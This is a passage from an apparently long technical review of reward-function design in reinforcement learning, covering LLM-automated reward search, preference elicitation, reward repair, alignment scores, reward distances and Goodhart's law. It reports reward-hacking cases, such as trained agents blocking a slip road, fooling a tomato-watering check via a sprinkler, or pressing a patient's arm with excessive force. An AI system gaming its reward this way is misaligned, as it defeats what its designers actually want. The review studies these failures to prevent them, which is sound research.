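Although 47% of each group succeeded in the headline tests, this doesn't show that novices can write rewards as well as Booth's experts, because the tasks differed. Rani and colleagues' participants had to reproduce one behaviour they had just watched, in a world without chance events where the robot couldn't get stuck in a loop. The experts had to cover layouts they might never have seen, and looping at the water was the problem participant 25 ran into. The novices' result does suggest that people can handle scores when they can see exactly what behaviour the scores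 are meant to produce.

### Automating the loop

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. They write several candidate rewards as code, train an agent on each, keep the best and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and tests 30 of the design choices behind them. Only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the training results and keeping the best version of the agent from each run.

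Some policies scored well without behaving sensibly. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automation speeds up the search, but someone still has to supply a measure of success, and these measures could be hacked. Simple scripted movements such as hopping backwards earned about as much as the trained walkers.

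### From objectives to reward terms

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose replacing trial and error with a fixed procedure that non-experts could follow. The designer works out what people value, finds ways to measure it, and sets the weights by asking questions. The designer doesn't have to train an agent until the reward is finished. The procedure develops a sketch from Knox's slides, where he remarks that reward design has no best practices yet.

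The designer first lists everything the task should achieve, then keeps asking why each item matters until the answers are things that matter in themselves. Shi and Knox take this idea from Ralph Keeney's 1992 book on decision-making, *Value-Focused Thinking*. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and roadworks matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money.

In Hungry-Thirsty, this step alone might have prevented participant 25's mistake. Thirst matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat, so the step would remove thirst from the list and leave time without hunger as the only objective.

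Each remaining objective then needs one or more outcome variables, which are measurable results of a trajectory. Saving time becomes trip duration in seconds, and saving money becomes cost in dollars. Other objectives can be hard to measure. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes) as a measure of collisions, but an emergency stop that prevents a crash also produces a high peak. Knox had also asked, in the slides, for variables that add up over a trajectory. A peak over a whole trip is not a sum of separate amounts for each step, so the designer would have to make the reward depend on the highest value so far.

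The list of variables may now be long, expensive to measure and full of overlaps. To shorten it, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and gives each variable a cost. A variable is covered if the designer chooses it. It is also covered if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered, since the causes are supposed to account for it.

Suppose that jerk and cabin temperature together determine passenger discomfort. If surveying passengers costs 10 and each sensor costs 1, the two sensors are cheaper, at a total of 2. If each sensor costs 6, the survey is cheaper. In a large graph, the task is to find the cheapest set of variables that blocks every path from the original causes to the variables the designer cares about. Shi and Knox prove that this is equivalent to a standard problem about the capacity of pipe networks, which computers solve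 quickly.

However, replacing an effect with its causes is safe only if the graph includes all the causes that matter and the reward combines them correctly. Passengers, for example, may tolerate a jolt on a bumpy road that they would resent on a smooth one. This step can also bring back variables that the first step removed. Thirst is a cause of hunger, so if hunger were hard to measure, the algorithm could put thirst back into the reward. Knox advises specifying how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, and rewarding causes moves some way back towards shaping.

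### Ten questions about time and money

Once the designer has chosen the variables x₁, …, xₙ, the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all the weights doesn't change how trajectories rank. The designer finds the ratios by describing pairs of invented trajectories and asking the stakeholder which is better. If the stakeholder prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, that rules out every set of weights that doesn't give A the higher return. The remaining sets form the feasible region. The algorithm picks each question so that either answer removes about half of this region.

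Suppose trips differ only in minutes saved and dollars saved, both with positive weights. The two weights define a direction at an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and a minute is worth tan θ dollars. The first question is whether the stakeholder would pay $10 to save ten minutes. This tests 45 degrees, where a minute is worth one dollar.

Suppose a minute is really worth 50 cents to this person, which corresponds to 26.57 degrees. The answer is no, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 45 degrees. The midpoint is now 22.5 degrees, so the next question offers ten minutes for $4.14. The answer is yes, which leaves 22.5 to 45 degrees. The third offer is $6.68 and the answer is no. After ten answers the remaining range is

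90° / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.09°

The value of a minute now lies between 49.95 and 50.14 cents.

With more variables, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the acceptable error. Greater precision therefore takes few extra questions. In the two-variable case, making the answer ten times as precise takes only three or four more. A designer who adjusts several weights by training an agent for each attempt could easily spend more effort and learn less.

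### If the answers are wrong

The tenth question in the example is whether the stakeholder would pay $5.01 to save ten minutes that are worth $5.00 to them. Hardly anyone could answer that reliably. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in robotics in *Asking Easy Questions*. A robot that chooses questions to eliminate as many possibilities as it can may ask whether someone would rather see it reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question is ideal in theory, but people can't tell the two speeds apart.

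A single wrong answer can permanently skew the estimate. Suppose the stakeholder mistakenly turns down ten minutes for $4.14 on the second question. The algorithm discards everything above 22.5 degrees, including the true value. Correct answers to the remaining eight questions push the estimate up against that limit, and it settles between 41.2 and 41.4 cents, which looks as precise as the correct result. The algorithm never asks about anything it has already settled, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but a conflict is also how a designer would discover a mistake.

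Bıyık and colleagues address this by choosing questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. The robot learned faster in their simulations, and people who tried the method found its questions easier. They also derive a rule for stopping when another question would no longer be worth asking. In the example above, the questions would probably stop well before the tenth.

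Market researchers, too, have long narrowed down customers' preferences by ruling out regions of possible weights, and *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes versions of this method that allow for a limited number of inconsistent answers. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) assumes perfect answers, as Shi and Knox do, but outlines a fix that gives each answer a switch to reverse it if it seems to be an error. The switch is useful only if some questions overlap, so a version that tolerates errors would need more questions.

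### Straight-line trade-offs and invented trips

The weighted sum assumes that each extra minute matters as much as the last. For someone catching a flight, a ten-minute delay may not matter, while a twenty-minute delay may make them miss it. Shi and Knox reply that the variables can capture such effects, for instance by counting missed flights separately. This works, but the designer has to know about the effect beforehand, because the questions only set weights for variables already chosen.

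The same assumption determines how the agent treats risk. Under a weighted sum, a 10% chance of a 100-minute delay is exactly as bad as a certain delay of ten minutes. Many people would disagree, but the procedure compares only definite trajectories, so it wouldn't reveal this. Several of the driving rewards failed in how they treated risk. Shi and Knox don't include questions about lotteries, though these would fit into the same framework because a lottery's expected return is also a weighted sum.

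The stakeholder must also be able to judge trips that never happened and may be impossible. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and keeping the examples close to realistic ones. Their paper contains proofs and worked tables but no experiments, with either human or simulated stakeholders.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) reports the closest test. In its method, EARS, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a small set of measurable features. EARS then fits linear weights to preferences between imagined trajectories that differ in at most two features. The paper applies EARS to setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to patients with diabetes and controlling traffic, with two true objectives for each.

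In the version closest to practical use, another language model answered the questions after reading a written description of what the stakeholder wanted. The researchers scored each reward by how well it ranked real trajectories, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with the true objective. On one insulin objective, EARS scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description. On one traffic objective, EARS scored about zero, compared with 0.27 for the direct method.

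These results support the idea that imagined trajectories can carry enough information to fit a useful reward. They provide little evidence about people, because every preference came from a language model or the true reward function. The tests with the true reward function also used 1,000 or 2,000 preferences, far more than anyone would want to give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can reason sensibly about physically impossible trajectories.

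### Repairing a faulty reward

A designer who already has a flawed reward might prefer to correct it than to start again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the handwritten reward and learn a correction g to add to it:

r_repaired = r_handwritten + g

The procedure trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which might imitate past human decisions. A person picks the better trajectory in each pair. The procedure then adjusts g to fit these choices, trains a new agent and repeats.

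Many corrections could fit the same answers, so the method favours small ones. Where the handwritten reward already ranks a pair correctly, it keeps g close to zero. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's. The reasoning is that reward hacking usually comes from giving bad behaviour too much reward. These preferences weaken over successive rounds, in case the handwritten reward has some other kind of fault.

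The team tested the method on four tasks with rewards known to produce unwanted behaviour. In the traffic task, the handwritten reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the cars trained on it blocked a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. In the pandemic task, the reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules in place even when infections were low. In the diabetes task, the reward prioritised the cost of treatment over the patient's health. The fourth task was a grid world where an agent had to water tomatoes but could visit a sprinkler that made them all look watered.

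Within the number of comparisons allowed, repair matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on all four tasks. After two rounds of correction, it was well ahead on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on traffic. The repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference policy on every task, and the method still worked when the reference policy acted at random. On the insulin task, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the reward still had faults the agent could exploit.

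As with EARS, simulated judges gave all the answers. They compared whole trajectories, up to 5,760 steps long in the insulin task, using the true reward plus some random error. A doctor comparing records that long might make mistakes that are less random.

Unlike Shi and Knox's procedure, repair doesn't require the designer to start with a complete list of objectives, a causal graph or an assumption that trade-offs are linear. But it requires a new agent for every round, and the correction is a neural network, which is much harder to inspect than a few weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judge success by how well the trained policy performs, whereas Shi and Knox aim for a reward that ranks all trajectories correctly.

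Participant 25's reward would be a good candidate for repair. The agent would stand at the water, so a judge would prefer almost any reference policy that sometimes ate, and the correction would lower the reward for drinking. The flaw in Participant 23's reward would be harder to detect because the reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners. If the agent were trained only on that layout, a judge would see nothing to correct.

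## Scoring rewards against human rankings in Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo

Ranking a few trajectories from the harder Hungry-Thirsty layout could have exposed the flaw in Participant 23's reward before anyone trained an agent. Muslimani and colleagues quantified this kind of check with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely an objective's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Unlike the tests for the driving rewards, it gives partial credit when the two rankings agree only in part.

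### Counting agreements

A person looks at pairs of trajectories, or of trajectory lotteries, and says which is better or that they are equally good. The designer then calculates the expected return of each option and checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order. The score is Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

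P is the number of pairs that the person and the objective rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the objective, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the earlier driving example, the returns were 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked, −50 for crashing and 4 for the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash. These four options form six pairs. Someone who would rather stay parked than take the gamble agrees with the objective on five pairs and disagrees on one, so the score is

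(5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67

The score does not measure how wrong a ranking is. Any return for a crash between 0 and −90 gives 0.67, whether the penalty is 1 or 89. At exactly −90, the gamble ties with staying parked, and the score rises to 5/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91. Below −90, the score is a perfect 1, even if the stakeholder would refuse a 1% chance of crashing, a preference that requires a return below −990. To detect that fault, the designer would have to add a lottery with a smaller chance of a crash.

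The score applies to a reward function and a discount factor together, because returns depend on both. Suppose one trajectory earns 10 on its first step and another earns 15 on its sixth. With γ = 0.99, the second has the higher return (14.3 versus 10). With γ = 0.9, its return falls to 8.9, so the ranking reverses and the same reward function can get a different score.

Muslimani and colleagues' theorem on potential-based shaping carries over to the score. In endless tasks, shaping leaves the score unchanged as long as the two options in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. In a finite clip of T steps, however, shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The first term is small only for long clips. With γ = 0.99, the potential of the last state keeps 82% of its value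 after 20 steps and 13% after 200. Even harmless shaping can therefore change the score when the clips being compared end in different states.

### Distances from a known reward

Other measures compare a reward function with the true one. Gleave and colleagues proposed the first of these, EPIC, which begins by removing any potential-based shaping from both rewards. It replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

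R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping has raised the potential of s by 3, it has lowered R(s, a, s′) by 3. It has also lowered the average of R(s, A, S′) by 3, and subtracting that average cancels the change. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

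EPIC's random states cause problems when the reward is learned. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward is likely to be arbitrarily wrong on these transitions because its training data contained nothing similar. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to pick next states that could plausibly follow.

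Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and proved that their family of distances bounds regret, the true reward lost by following the wrong reward function, from both above and below. A small distance ensures that the worst-case regret is small, and a large distance means that some choice of policies would cause large regret. In 49,152 comparisons between random rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The distance is harder to estimate in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimate for two rewards that differed only by shaping was about 0.9 when the right answer was 0, although the method still ranked the rewards it compared in the expected order.

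All three distances require a true reward function, which a designer seldom has. They are most useful in benchmarks, where researchers hide a known reward and test whether an algorithm can recover it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can also be used in benchmarks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it to compare five reward-learning methods on three simulated robots. The paper's own method came closest to the true reward on two robots, but on the third it scored 0.60, while an older method scored 0.88.

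### Choosing between finished rewards

In a study of 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty task. Participants reviewed a ranking of 12 trajectories and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw each reward's score, and 95% when a plot showed where the rankings differed. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score and 1.83 with the plot.

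Each participant worked under all three conditions, so even 11 people provide fair evidence for a gap this large. But the choices were easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the better reward averaged about 30 to 50 steps without hunger, while those trained on the other averaged fewer than two. The participants were also told that the ranking came from an expert, but the researchers had generated it from the number of steps without hunger. The study therefore shows that a score based on correct rankings helps people find the better reward, but not how well the score works when a real expert makes mistakes.

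Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, which a person could rank in one sitting. To test whether so few are enough, the team scored 54 reward functions using small samples and compared these scores with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The correlation averaged 0.83 for samples of 12 and 0.93 for samples of 25. This is encouraging for a small grid world, but tasks that allow more varied behaviour probably need more trajectories.

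### Tuning eight weights in Lunar Lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners the harder task of setting a reward's weights themselves. They used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The eight weights covered progress towards the pad, changes in speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the main and side engines, crashing, and landing safely. One of the researchers chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs of video clips. The 11 participants saw 15 of these pairs.

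Every time participants changed a weight, they saw the new returns for both clips in each pair, so they could check the pairs one by one. Six participants also saw the score and five did not. The experiment therefore tested whether a single summary number helps people who can already see the returns for every pair.

The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and ran 125 test landings. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of tests for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. Participants with the score also reported a lower workload, 2.8 against 4.1, although they adjusted their weights almost as often, an average of 44 times compared with 50.

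The individual results, from the paper's appendix, are more revealing than the averages.

| Score of final reward | Saw the score while tuning | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

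The 20% success rate in the group without the score comes from one person who succeeded almost every time and four who never did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test. If one of those four had written a reward that worked, the difference would no longer have been significant. The study is some evidence that the score helps, but we can learn very little from it about how much.

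All three rewards in the table that scored below 0.5 failed, so a low score is a useful warning. Scores between 0.6 and 0.7 hardly distinguish good rewards from bad ones. The reward that scored 0.62 produced a landing on the pad every time, while the one that scored 0.68 never did.

Those two rewards were almost the same. Both gave 10 for a safe landing and −10 for a crash, with equal weights on progress and leg contact. The reward that failed also subtracted 0.1 for every step with an engine on and penalised tilting ten times as heavily. If an engine runs for 200 steps, the engine penalty totals 20, which equals the difference between the rewards for landing and crashing. This penalty may even have improved the score, because when both clips in a pair showed failures, the researcher preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. Every pair counts equally, so a reward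 can score well by ranking failures correctly even if it discourages successful landings.

The coefficient may be more reliable with more comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to filter candidate rewards for a racing game, then tested how well it predicted which agents would be preferred after training. Using samples from a pool of 400 preferences, the predictions became reliable only once the sample was large enough. The main experiments had collected at most 40 preferences, so the filter had probably contributed little.

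### Learning a reward that maximises the score

Since tuning by hand took so much effort, Muslimani and colleagues looked for a way to have an algorithm set the weights. The original score is unsuitable because a slight change to a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, which gives the algorithm no hint about which way to go. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, averages this quantity over all the pairs:

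y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the constant α sets how sharply it does so. As α grows without limit, Soft-TAC approaches the original score (for pairs without ties). The algorithm adjusts the reward to maximize the average.

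The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is cross-entropy, the loss that goes with Christiano and colleagues' preference model. The two differ most on pairs that the current reward ranks opposite to the person's answer by a wide margin. Suppose the person preferred the first trajectory, but its return is lower by 3. Both losses move the return gap towards the person's answer, but the cross-entropy gradient has magnitude 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, while the Soft-TAC gradient with α = 1 has magnitude only 0.01. Nearly ignoring the answer is sensible if it was a mistake, but Soft-TAC also nearly ignores a correct answer about a rare danger that the reward has missed, because it can't distinguish the two cases.

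Muslimani and colleagues prove that mistaken answers don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, on three conditions:

- For every pair, the chance of a wrong answer is below 50%, though it may differ from pair to pair.
- Some reward among those the algorithm can choose from fits all the true preferences.
- α goes to infinity.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single pair. In the limit, the loss is 0 if the reward matches the recorded answer and 2 if it contradicts it. If people answer wrongly 30% of the time, a reward that ranks the pair correctly has an average loss of 0.6, and one that ranks it wrongly has an average loss of 1.4. Ranking the pair correctly gives a lower average loss as long as the error rate is below half, and by the second condition a single reward can rank every pair correctly.

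Each condition could fail in practice. If a clip makes bad behaviour look good, most people may choose wrongly, and collecting more answers would reinforce the error. If no available reward fits every preference, the algorithm must get some pairs wrong, and noise can change which ones. The experiments also used α = 1, far from the limit. The theorem applies to the whole population of comparisons, but a designer has only a finite sample.

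In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two methods performed similarly on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their agents earned returns of about 1,011 and 991, far below the 2,540 earned by agents trained on the true reward.

### Fast, aggressive and timid cars

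The results were clearer in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The first task was to learn a reward for fast driving from 1,429 comparisons between recorded drives. Each comparison favored the drive with the shorter lap time, so these labels involved no human judgment. The algorithm learned only one weight, for progress along the track, and kept the rest of the game's usual reward.

Soft-TAC raised this weight from its default of 1.0 to 7.0, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5. With cross-entropy, a few pairs that the reward could not fit had enough influence to cancel out the others. The researchers then trained cars on the Circuit de la Sarthe, a 13.6 km track. The best lap times, averaged over 552 car models, were 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward.

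For the second task, people ranked videos of races from most aggressive to most timid, which produced 118 comparisons. Soft-TAC learned two weights, one rewarding overtaking and one penalising collisions. From the aggressive preferences, it learned a weight of 2.7 for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions. From the timid preferences, it learned a collision penalty of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking. Both weights were 0.5 by default.

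The two sets of weights produced distinct styles. Aggressive cars hit opponents and left the track more often than timid ones, and finished in better positions. But the aggressive cars did not overtake significantly more often or finish significantly higher than cars trained on the default reward, probably because collisions and detours onto the grass slowed them down. For every reward, the researchers chose which trained policies to evaluate by how well they showed the intended style, so the results probably overstate how extreme a typical trained car would be.

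These experiments show that comparisons can usefully set one or two weights when experts have supplied the rest of the reward. They are much weaker evidence that the method could learn a racing reward from scratch, especially given the results on Hopper.

### Trajectories missing from the sample

A perfect score guarantees agreement with the human rankings only for the pairs in the sample. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and the sample may contain nothing like that behaviour. For example, the points-based reward in OpenAI's boat race could have scored very well on a sample with no boat circling in the lagoon.

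Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to testing a learned reward on comparisons held out from training. The test measures accuracy on one distribution of behaviour, but optimising the reward necessarily produces another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference in accuracy between the two a reward-model generalization gap. It adds that high accuracy on held-out preferences can hide consistent failures on one kind of prompt or for a minority of raters.

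Gleave and colleagues' bound on regret shows how much coverage matters. It has the form

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as common under either reward's best policy as it is in the sample. If a transition makes up 1 in 10,000 of the sample, but half of the transitions at some time step under one reward's best policy, then K is at least 5,000 and the bound is thousands of times looser than for a well-matched sample. If the sample leaves that transition out, no value of K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 also makes the bound ten times looser.

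The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient has no comparable bound. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling qualitatively different behaviour, and they used partly trained agents to generate it. This helps with the kinds of failure that such agents run into. But the sample may still not include an exploit that appears only after long training, so a designer would need to add new trajectories and collect new judgments as the agent improves.

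### Stopping before the true reward falls

If nobody can be sure that a reward is right, another option is to optimise it less. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied when optimising less would help. They created small environments, including grid worlds and random ones, and paired a true reward with proxies that differed from it to varying degrees. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, optimising the proxy harder first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

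Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its expected return rises fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, which still improves the proxy but may make the true reward worse.

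If the designer knows that the two rewards are at most θ degrees apart, training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. For θ = 30°, the threshold is half the greatest possible rate. Until the rate falls below that, training moves in a direction less than 60 degrees from the proxy's, and so less than 90 degrees from that of any reward that could be the true one.

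The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the allowed angle might begin to fall. If the true reward is further away than the angle θ that the designer assumes, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues could calculate the angle because they had created both rewards. A designer would have to estimate it, and agreement on a sample of pairs is not enough to determine it, because the angle depends on every possible policy.

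The drops also tended to be smaller at lower discount factors, but the correlation was only 0.07, so lowering the discount factor would be a poor safeguard.

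## What people mean when they compare two short clips of behaviour

An algorithm that fits a reward to people's comparisons needs an assumption about what people are comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward in each clip, and the Lunar Lander and racing experiments relied on the same assumption. If people judge something else, the algorithm can fit their answers closely and still learn the wrong reward.

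### Clips and whole trajectories

An aligned objective has to rank whole trajectories, but these can take a very long time to watch. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of car journeys that last for hours. Short clips also yield more information for the same viewing time, because each answer is only a choice between two options, however long the clips are. Cutting a pair of half-hour drives into one-minute clips yields thirty answers instead of one.

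Long trajectories also make it hard to tell which step led to the judgment. A doctor who says one long record of insulin doses looks worse than another hasn't said which doses were at fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who repaired faulty rewards with comparisons of whole trajectories, suspect this problem explains the noise in their results. In principle, enough comparisons would solve it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward for every step the agent can reach, up to harmless potential-based shaping. The proof assumes that people add up rewards and make errors at exactly the rates in Christiano and colleagues' formula.

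Short clips make it easier to locate the good and bad steps, but they don't show what happens next. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the impact, while another shows a car avoiding such a crash but getting scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so adding up the reward favours the car that is about to crash. Most people would take the coming crash into account and prefer the second clip.

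When Assmus and colleagues varied segment length in a small test of their own algorithm, both very short and very long segments could make the results worse, so the best length lies somewhere in between.

### Partial return and regret

The car and the wall come from *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, in which Knox and colleagues compared two preference models. The usual one uses partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

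P(segment 1 preferred) = logistic(partial return₁ − partial return₂)

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which makes this the Bradley-Terry formula in a shorter form.

Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return an agent can get from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the highest it can get after taking action a there. Then

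regret = sum over the steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(segment 1 preferred) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

If nothing in the task depends on chance, the values of the states in the middle cancel, leaving

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

Regret therefore takes account of the reward inside the clip, where the agent started and where the clip leaves it.

Suppose two agents each start five steps from a goal and receive −1 per step, without discounting. One takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first formula predicts an even split. The agent that walked away is now seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, while the other agent's is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second formula makes the much more plausible prediction that, 98% of the time, people will choose the agent that approached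 the goal.

The two formulas agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing depends on chance. This is one reason Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole trajectories in their simulations.

Partial return and regret can also rank clips differently when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. Partial return ranks a clip of someone winning above a clip of someone keeping their money, while regret ranks them the other way round.

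### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable if people choose by regret. Any reward function and discount factor that reproduce all of a person's answers have the same best policies as the person's own. The proof relies on the fact that a segment has zero regret if it contains only best actions and positive regret otherwise. The segments that people rank highest therefore reveal which actions are best. The theorem guarantees only that the best policies match, which is less than alignment requires.

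Partial return has no such guarantee. It can fail when people answer without error, when trajectories can differ in length, and when each segment is a single step.

Even when people answer without error, their answers may not show which choice is best. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is better on average if the prize is 11, but worse if it is 9. People who add up the reward would give the same answers in both cases, ranking winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing.

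The same thing can happen when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building at once for a reward of −10, or take a detour of two steps with equal negative rewards. The detour is better if each step gives −4, for a total of −8, and worse if each gives −6, for a total of −12. But when people compare single steps, they prefer both −4 and −6 to −10.

Errors reveal the size of the gap in reward because, under the usual formula, they become rarer as the gap grows. In the gamble, people would choose the safe clip over the winning clip about 1.7 times in 100,000 if the prize is 11 and 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9, and an algorithm with enough data could tell these rates apart. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of human error would not reveal the size of the gap. They also show that comparing lotteries would reveal it without relying on errors, and would determine the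 reward up to its scale and harmless shaping.

When trajectories can differ in length, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which actions are best, but under partial return, comparisons of equally long clips cannot identify that constant. A regret model avoids this problem because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the preferences the model predicts. Knox and colleagues found that partial return performed catastrophically in grid worlds that end at a goal unless they added a workaround. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by allowing clips of different lengths, including an empty one, since comparing a step with an empty clip shows whether the step is worth more than zero.

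If people compare segments by partial return, their preferences over single-step segments don't reveal the discount factor γ. Discounting reduces only later rewards, and a single step has none, so its partial return is the same at every γ. A person who hardly cares about the future and one who cares a lot could give identical answers, although different policies would suit them. Someone else then has to choose γ. If people compare by regret, even single-step preferences contain information about γ, because V\* and Q\* include discounted future rewards. This matters in practice because preference data for language models usually consists of comparisons between single replies.

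### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which formula describes people better. In their task, a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the trip. Each ordinary road cell subtracts 1 and each brick cell subtracts 2, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The researchers explained these rewards as dollars and had people practise driving the van. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

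They scored each formula by its cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 54% and 57%, so neither formula predicted individual answers very well. This is partly because people could answer "same", and no prediction can score below 0.69 on such an answer.

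People also paid attention to where the clips started and ended. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

The researchers then learned rewards from the answers and calculated the best policy for each reward. With about 180 or more comparisons, both formulas always led to nearly the best possible behaviour. With roughly 18 to 90, regret did so more often than partial return. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help partial return, and without that batch its policies did worse than moving at random.

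Regret also did better in 100 randomly generated delivery grids, where each formula was used to learn from simulated answers that followed it exactly. Its advantage therefore comes partly from the answers it generates, which contain more useful information, and not only from describing people better.

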